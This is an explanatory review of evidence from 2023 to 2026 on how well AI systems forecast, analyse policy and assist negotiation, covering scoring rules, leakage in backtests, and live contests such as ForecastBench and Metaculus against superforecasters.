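# How Useful Current AI Is for Forecasting, Policy Analysis and Negotiation: The Evidence, 2023–2026

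## The question and the measures used to answer it

People have begun to hand some of the work of forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation to artificial intelligence. In forecasting, a system estimates how likely a future event is. In policy analysis, it compares the effects of different courses of action. In negotiation, it helps people, companies or states find terms they can all accept, or bargains on their behalf. Most of the systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, combined with other software.

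Forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation have everyday uses in business and government. They also matter to people who expect AI to sharply speed up its own development and hope that the AI available before then will help the world prepare. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how good the systems are and partly on how people use them.

### Takeoff and the time before it

Takeoff, or an intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI does most AI research and capabilities therefore grow much faster than before. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes years of progress happening in months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but software able to do their jobs could run in enough copies to match millions of extra researchers. These copies would build better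 successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. This loop could slow if each advance takes more effort than the last or if some tasks are hard to automate. GovAI thinks, on preliminary evidence, that the loop could overcome both obstacles. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues the skeptical case.

Pre-takeoff AI means the systems available before such a period is well under way. The term refers to a time, not a level of ability, so it covers both GPT-4 in 2023 and the far stronger models of late 2026. AI does not yet seem to do most of the research. Anthropic, a leading developer, reported that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI.

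METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and notes that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

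AI help would be worth having before takeoff as well as during it, because some measures, such as agreements to share power afterward, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. During takeoff, technology would speed up in this way, but human thought and the schedules of institutions would not.

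### Three ways AI might help

The first is forecasting. Forecasts sometimes lead governments to act. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of AI forecasting, notes that predictions of the Covid-19 pandemic in early 2020 prompted local lockdowns. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, emphasizes forecasts of new technologies and their strategic consequences. It adds that if rivals trusted a system with a strong public record, the system could bring their expectations closer together.

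Judging a policy takes more than a single forecast. An official who learns that thieves will probably steal an AI model next year still does not know whether a new security rule would stop them. To judge the rule, the official needs the probability of theft with it and the probability without it, but can later observe what happened in only one of those cases.

AI might also help parties reach agreements. Negotiators often miss deals that everyone would prefer, and Forethought says this problem is worse when time is short, many parties are involved, or the parties have information they can't safely share. AI tools could consider far more possible terms than a human team, or process each side's private information without revealing it. They could also help check that the parties keep to a deal, since some agreements fail only because the parties can't trust each other to comply.

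### From a good test score to a better outcome

Here, a forecasting system means a language model together with the software that searches for news, prompts the model and combines its answers. Suppose such a system gives a 15% chance that attackers will disable part of a country's power grid in the next three months. Grid operators could patch their equipment before an attack. Five conditions must hold for the forecast to do any good.

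| What has to hold | How it could fail here | Studies that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | The real chance is 2% | Tests on past questions; live contests against people; policy benchmarks |
| It is accurate on questions that matter | It does well on company results, and nobody has tested it on attacks | Tests of forecasts about choices and causes; crisis simulations |
| The answer comes early enough | Patching takes four months | Scores at different time horizons; dates at which AI reached a given skill, set beside estimates of takeoff |
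| Someone acts on it | The minister distrusts the number or never sees it | Randomized experiments with people; records of real use |
| The other side does not gain as much | The attackers run the same system and strike sooner | Bargaining studies with AI on one side or on both |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure because the outcome of each question eventually becomes known. In a backtest, the testers already know the answers, and information about them may leak to the model despite efforts to hide it. A live contest avoids this problem because the events haven't happened yet, but the testers have to wait for them and usually have fewer questions.

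Contest organizers also choose questions that are convenient to ask. Typical questions in the spring 2026 contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets AI systems against people, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Karger and colleagues generate some of their questions from a template, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Skill at such questions may well carry over to rarer and larger events, but the results of these contests are weak evidence that it does.

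Experiments with people come closer to measuring how AI changes what people do. If researchers assign an AI assistant at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the assistant, though the participants may have little at stake. In records of real use, the stakes are real, but there is seldom a comparable group that decided without the tool. Whether and how people use these tools may come to matter more than how good the tools are. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as research becomes automated, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong forecasting and fact-finding systems quickly, and that building them will no longer be the main difficulty.

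Most studies test one user at a time, so it is easy to overlook whether the other side gains as much. A negotiator who gets a better price with AI may have done so at the other party's expense. Forethought, which favors building such tools, warns that some of them could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. Its *AI for Civilizational Sanity* discusses the related worry that coordination technology might help collusion more than healthy cooperation.

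### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it does not. Testers average the scores over all questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

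Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best score on average only by reporting the probability he or she believes. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 90% to look more decisive would give 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

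Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. In Metaculus's contest in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. A program that answered 20% to every question, regardless of its content, would have scored 0.16. On a set where half the events happened, the same program would score 0.34.

That program would also have been perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives the example that outcomes a forecaster gives 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful in an adviser but not sufficient, because a good forecaster must also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Developers can partly correct poor calibration afterward by fitting a curve to old forecasts and using it to adjust new ones. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis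 of analyses by Metaculus, reports that this improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, but the curve cannot separate two events to which the system gave the same probability.

To compare two forecasters directly, Metaculus gives both the same questions and uses a head-to-head score. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* defines it, for a question that resolves Yes, as

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

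where ln is the natural logarithm. If an AI system gave 0.7 to an event, its human rival gave 0.8, and the event happened, the system scores 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −13. If the event did not happen, the comparison is between the 0.3 and the 0.2 that they gave to No, and the system scores about +41. Zero means equal accuracy. Small averages read roughly as percentages, so that an average of −10 means the system typically put about 10% less probability on what happened than its rival did.

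Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. On the head-to-head scale, the forecaster who says 99.9% gains about 1 point if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the loss on one question to 691 points. A single loss of that size would still shift an average over 100 questions by almost 7 points, so averages from short contests are noisy.

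### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose an AI system and a team of expert forecasters answer the same 100 questions. The system's average head-to-head score is −6, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 2. The interval is, loosely, the range of true averages that fit the results reasonably well. It contains 0, so the researchers cannot rule out equal skill and report no statistically significant difference.

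The range also includes −14, which the data fit exactly as well as they fit 2. At −14, the system would be putting about 13% less probability on what happens than the experts do, which is a clear gap. The contest therefore does not show which is better or that the two are equally good.

To show near-equality, the researchers would first have to choose the largest gap they would ignore, say 3 points either way, and then find that the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. This takes many questions because the interval's width shrinks only with the square root of their number. Narrowing this interval from 8 points on each side to 2 would take about 1,600 questions, and the contest had 100. Karger and colleagues note that expert forecasters are expensive, and their own human panels were given 200 questions, while the models were given 1,000.

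Readers can mistake a gap that is not statistically significant for a tie. In the last quarter of 2024, the professionals led the top AI system on Metaculus, but the lead fell short of significance, with a p-value of 0.079. This means that a gap at least that large would have had a 7.9% chance of occurring if the two sides were equally good. The professionals then clearly won the next two contests. After the much closer result of spring 2026, Metaculus cautioned that a non-significant gap "should not be confused with a tie".

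The same applies to experiments with people. If an AI assistant raises agreement in a discussion group by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −9 to 11, the assistant may be quite helpful, useless or harmful. A statistically significant difference, on the other hand, may be too small to matter, as when a test with many questions gives an interval from −2.5 to −0.5.

### Accuracy and the value of a forecast

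Suppose patching the power grid costs 10 units and would prevent the entire 100-unit loss from an attack. Without the patch, the expected loss is 100 units times the probability of an attack, so patching is worthwhile when that probability is above 10%.

At a forecast of 8%, the expected loss is 8, so the operators do nothing. If a better system moves the forecast to 15%, the expected loss is 15 and they patch. If 15% is the right figure, the improvement saves 5 on average. If the better system instead moves the forecast from 60% to 70%, the improvement saves nothing, because the operators would patch at either figure.

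The Brier score ranks these two improvements in the wrong order. Moving a forecast to the correct probability lowers the expected score by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.0049 for the step from 8% to 15% and 0.01 for the step from 60% to 70%. The second step is worthless but earns about twice as much credit. The head-to-head score rates the two steps about the same, at 2.7 and 2.2 points respectively. Neither measure accounts for the threshold for action, which differs from one decision to another; an operator who could patch for 1, for example, would already have acted at 8%.

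The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If patching would prevent only half of the loss, it would avert 50 instead of 100. The threshold would then rise to 20%, and the move from 8% to 15% would no longer change the decision. A system can be good at predicting attacks without being able to estimate how well the patches work, which is a question about cause and effect.

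## How AI forecasting systems are built and tested on past questions

A language model on its own is a poor forecaster. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 14 models, without access to news, about events after their training data ended. Most scored about the same as answering 50% to every question. Developers therefore add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, steps and instructions.

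### From a question to a probability

Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A system like that of Cassi, an AI forecasting company, would first split this into smaller questions, such as whether OpenAI had hired banks, and turn them into search queries. It would fetch recent articles through a search service and discard the irrelevant and outdated ones. Several models would each read the remaining articles and give a probability. Another model would then examine their reasoning and produce the final forecast.

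*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes this pipeline as it stood when Cassi tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). At the time, the pipeline used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to make the forecasts. By July 2026 Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organizes information but kept the overall design, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

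When a question comes from a prediction market or a similar platform and Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. The version with this step had a Brier score nearly 0.01 better than the version without it, but some of that accuracy comes from the human traders. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a system that looks up the crowd's forecast can match the crowd without any skill of its own. They prefer to measure how much a system improves on the crowd.

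The AI company xAI tied with Cassi using a much simpler method. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model each question, along with standard search and programming tools, and averaged eight of the model's forecasts. The two systems used different models, so Cassi's extra steps may still have helped.

According to its builder, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 contest among bots, runs several searches at once using the news service AskNews, the search company Perplexity and GPT-5. Other components take screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and read them. The bot then forecasts several times, combines the results and checks that they fit the platform's rules. Metaculus relays the builder's description but doesn't attribute the win to any part of it.

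Metaculus runs simpler bots of its own for comparison. Each one typically searches for news and puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, which casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down:

- the time left until the outcome
- the outcome if nothing changes
- a scenario that ends in No
- a scenario that ends in Yes

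The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice suits Metaculus, where about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve No. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.

### What each part contributes

In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 of these bots with the same prompt, mostly to compare models. It ranked them by peer score, which works like the head-to-head score but compares each bot with the whole field, so 0 is average. GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting came first with 11.3. Its confidence interval (7.2 to 15.5) overlapped those of the next several bots, including one that used o3, the clear winner in the second quarter of 2025.

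More reasoning helped more consistently. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, although the comparisons are not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, separated a model's judgment from its skill at searching. On 1,499 questions about late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro worked from research that GPT-5 had gathered, so its lead did not come from better searching. On some of the questions, they also tested adding sub-questions, the first step in Cassi's pipeline, which improved the score from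 0.141 to 0.132.

Scaffolds have mattered more since most builders moved to strong models. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus calculated that the top five bots with scaffolds in the fall contest beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the gain from good scaffolding equaled about nine months of model progress. The true figure is probably lower, because the top five of 134 bots likely had some luck.

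FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a more controlled test in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). It ran the same models, prompts and questions through its own scaffold and through the scaffolds that the models' developers supply. GPT-5.5 did better in its developer's scaffold, by 0.009 on a scale like the Brier score, but each forecast cost about four times as much. The gain did not carry over to Claude Opus 4.8, for which switching to its developer's scaffold made no significant difference at high reasoning effort and worsened the score by 0.007 at maximum effort.

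It is less clear whether the choice of search provider matters. Eleven of Metaculus's bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements, and Metaculus found no clear winner, but the test was too noisy to show much. The interval for AskNews overlapped even that of a bot that did no research. Halawi and colleagues used more questions (914) and did find that news helped. Without it, the Brier score of their system, using an ordinary version of GPT-4, worsened from 0.186 to 0.206.

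Combining forecasts from several bots helps up to a point. Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions, then tested teams of the highest-ranked ones against its professional forecasters on another set. The top bot alone scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Differences among those teams were within the noise, so no size in that range was clearly best. Larger teams did worse, and the decline leveled off at around 50 bots. Combining forecasts cancels some of the bots' errors, but this gain shrinks as the team grows, and each added bot is weaker than the last.

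Surveys of bot builders suggest what else might help, but they show only correlations. Metaculus compared 33 features of the spring 2026 bots with their scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, which would be statistically significant if it were the only feature tested. But testing 33 features would produce one or two such results by chance, and none was significant after Metaculus corrected for this.

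Some patterns from the previous survey also disappeared. Among the fall 2025 prize winners, bots that capped their most extreme probabilities tended to score higher (correlation 0.48). In spring, the correlation was −0.03 among all bots that answered at least 100 questions.

### Training on resolved questions

Most builders use models as the developers released them, but builders can also train a model specifically to forecast, using questions whose answers are known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to do this with a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters. The model reads a question, reasons in writing and gives a probability. Its reward is the Brier score with the sign reversed.

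Training makes reasoning that earns higher rewards more likely. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, exaggerating confidence does not raise the expected reward. When the model fails to give a number, one version of the training gives a reward of −1, the worst possible, and a gentler version gives −0.25, the same as for an answer of 50%.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on such rewards matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The company Lightning Rod also trained its model Foresight-32B on past questions. On Metaculus questions kept out of its training, Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and had no such training. According to Metaculus, none of the small models trained this way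 has matched the best frontier models of its time.

The choice of reward also affects what the model becomes good at. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scoring rules as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120b. Most of the trained versions beat the untrained one. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not, while the version trained on a logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

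When a model is trained on past events, one training question can reveal the answer to another. If the model learns who won an election, it can use that answer later in training on a question about who won the earlier primaries. Paleka and colleagues note that putting the questions in date order only partly solves this. The model then always has the latest events to draw on, so it gets little practice at forecasting further ahead.

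### The parity claims of 2024

In 2024 several papers reported that AI systems had nearly matched or overtaken human crowds in backtests. Halawi and colleagues built a system that had many of the parts Cassi uses today. It searched for news, filtered and summarized the articles, collected six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4, and averaged them after trimming the extremes. On 914 questions from five platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better).

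The system did beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts that were made early, with plenty of articles, and while the crowd was unsure. Both scores are barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts scored 0.146 on the full set, slightly better than the crowd alone, so the system was more useful as an addition to the crowd than as a replacement.

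Later that year, Phan and colleagues made a stronger claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. On 177 Metaculus questions, their system scored 0.0934 and the crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). However, they had rescaled the system's probabilities with a fitted curve and had not rescaled the crowd's. Without rescaling, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier study, then ran the system on 324 newer questions, where it scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

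FutureSearch researchers argued in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) that such papers were misleading the public. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of their company's work obsolete. Halawi's rerun is stronger evidence because it used the same system on questions less likely to have leaked.

A system that matches the crowd may still be less accurate than the best forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared better than the crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that its system matched superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder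 set of questions from prediction markets.

### How answers leak into a backtest

News search is one way that later information can leak into a test on past questions. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

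Correct dates do not fully solve this, because today's search engines rank old pages using what has happened since. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Filters that remove pages mentioning later events would not remove this bias.

A model's training data may also contain the answer. Developers publish a cutoff date for these data, but they mean it as a rough guide for users. Phan and colleagues assumed an October 2023 cutoff for GPT-4o, but the model could name the new speaker of the US House of Representatives, elected late that month, and this was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using only questions about events after the model's release.

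The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a birthday due in 2026. If the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be No, because a Yes could not be known until 2026. For a question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, an early answer can only be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset and at least 10% of those in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whether the answer was Yes or No.

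Even a slight leak can distort a score. Suppose a model would have given 60% to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a trace of the outcome in its training data moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. That is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a halfway shift brings the same share of the improvement whatever the original forecast was.

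Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage does not work. Testers compare a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, because their information was fresher for events close to the cutoff.

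A model's information goes stale gradually, but memorized answers stop at the training cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in accuracy at that date. Alternatively, they compare the model with another whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. They found one sign of leakage among frontier models. They found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious, though they could have missed small leaks.

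### What backtests are still good for

Backtests are more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a system than for comparing a system with people. For each of the 1,907 resolved questions in its benchmark, FutureSearch saved tens of thousands of web pages before the answer was known. The search tool leaves out anything published after the simulated forecast date. The company can change one part of its system, rerun every question for about $2,000 and have the scores within hours. In a live contest, the news and the questions would change before the scores were available.

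Because both versions answer the same questions, the company can calculate the difference between their scores on each question and average the results, which removes much of the noise. Its own system beat the best single model in the comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. If both versions use the same model and documents, any leakage would probably help both, so it should distort the difference less than either score. Leakage can distort the difference more when the versions use different models, since one model's training data may include more of the answers.

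FutureSearch reports that rankings from its backtests track those from live questions. A team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of questions may still end up with a system that works only on that set, so the company treats live tournaments as the final test.

Questions from a single period also tend to depend on the same few events. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a system could have treated one candidate's victory as certain and based all its forecasts for 2025 on it. If that candidate won, the system would probably have beaten one that allowed for both results. When many systems compete, the top one may have ranked first because of such a guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

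Testers can find some errors before outcomes are known by checking whether a system's forecasts are logically consistent. If it gives 60% to a ceasefire by June and 55% to no ceasefire by June, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they must add up to 100%. A ceasefire by June also cannot be more likely than a ceasefire by December. Paleka and colleagues say that current models are not very consistent. These checks work on questions about the distant future, whose answers cannot leak to the system, but they cannot establish accuracy. A system that gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance would pass the first check but be useless.

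## Live contests between AI systems and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on live questions. Metaculus runs contests between bots and Pros, paid forecasters it selects for their strong records on its platform. By late 2026 the best AI systems had nearly caught up with the experts in both. However, the superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, and each Metaculus contest with Pros has only about 100 questions.

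### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. Forecasters answer each of these for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price roughly equals the traders' combined estimate of its probability.

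The institute prepares each set ten days before the forecasts are due. It gives forecasters that day's market price with every market question, or that day's crowd forecast if the platform has no trading.

The human scores come from a nine-day exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the benchmark uses their median. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model.

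AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If that price was 70% and the event happened, the market scores 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, or −0.05 after the adjustment. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

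The institute then converts the result to the Brier Index, on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters scored 68.9 overall. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster could get this score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

### The parity finding of July 2026

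In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the gap between the superforecasters and Cassi, the top system. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but p-values of about 0.15 could also occur if the superforecasters were somewhat better.

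By the fall, according to Harford, the gap had narrowed to 0.1 points, with the best AI system scoring 68.8, just below the superforecasters. The public scored 62.8, and ordinary language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

AI systems caught up on dataset questions first, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often similar things have happened, while market questions often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

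Alongside the announcement, the institute cautioned that its difficulty adjustment becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench. The institute does not appear to have published results from a new round by early December.

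### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, responded eight days after the announcement with *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, but outsiders can check most of its objections.

The company says the comparison sets constantly improving AI systems against a human score fixed in 2024. The superforecasters answered questions that were current at the time, so the age of their forecasts does not in itself make the comparison unfair. But the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, and it cannot show how well superforecasters would do now. They might do better, because top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

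Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams beat individuals, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. This is only partly right, because the second half of the exercise allowed discussion. But the superforecasters had only nine days, so they could not revise their forecasts over weeks or months as they do for clients.

The benchmark uses the median human forecast, which favors the humans when they are compared with a single model. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This matters less for Cassi, which combines several models.

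The choice of questions is a more serious problem. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions in disguise, because forecasters can largely answer them from sports and climate records. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision makers, who tend to ask about new situations with little data. Some market questions are closer to this, such as one Harford mentions about whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

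Some superforecasters surveyed by the institute had also raised the concern that an AI system could beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who argued that this will eventually happen if enough systems are tested every two weeks. Luck may well have helped whichever system came first, but it is less likely to explain why several developers got close at about the same time.

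Good Judgment adds that in its work for clients, AI has not matched superforecasters. It acknowledges that the sample is small and gives no figures.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that AI systems may simply be copying the market prices they receive. The institute had itself reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

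In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with public code, Dominus (2026) calculated what copying would achieve, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price given with the question | 70.9 |
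| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time. Giving them the price improved their scores by more than 16 points, but they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. The baseline models lack the tools that Cassi and its rivals use, so the best systems' scores would probably drop less without the price. Nobody has published a comparable test of those systems.

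Superforecasters saw the market prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Both the superforecasters and Cassi scored about 5 points more than they would have by copying the market.

Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price they were given. In a stricter test of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

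The analysis largely agrees with the institute's own methods and figures. Karger and colleagues describe giving forecasters the price, and reported in 2024 that the best model with it had a Brier score of 0.122, against 0.136 for the best model without it. Dominus also reproduces the superforecasters' published index from the code. The post says the 442 did worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was up to ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they received.

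Without the correction for multiple tests, only Cassi and the superforecasters clearly beat the market. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck on these questions could have contributed to both its selection and its result.

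The ranking of Cassi above the superforecasters is even less certain. Cassi beat the market by an average of 0.022 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, yet these count for half of their overall score.

Comparing index scores from different dates can also mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all its market questions to the adjusted score, and this average had risen by 37%.

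Comparing each score with the market on the same date avoids this problem. In April, copying the market price on the due date would have scored 76.3, so the leading AI system was slightly behind the market. In August, Cassi was 4 points ahead.

A system that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecasts when the two are combined, as Halawi and colleagues' system improved the crowd's. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, a combination of its system's forecasts and the market price was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price did not reflect.

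### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to *Not So Fast*, the newspaper ran the AI system on past decisions from November 2024 onward and took steps to keep later information from it. The system did about as well as the market.

The system's explanations suggest why. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said its starting points were the prediction market Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

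Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* cites a Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures on these decisions in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' forecast stayed at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90%.

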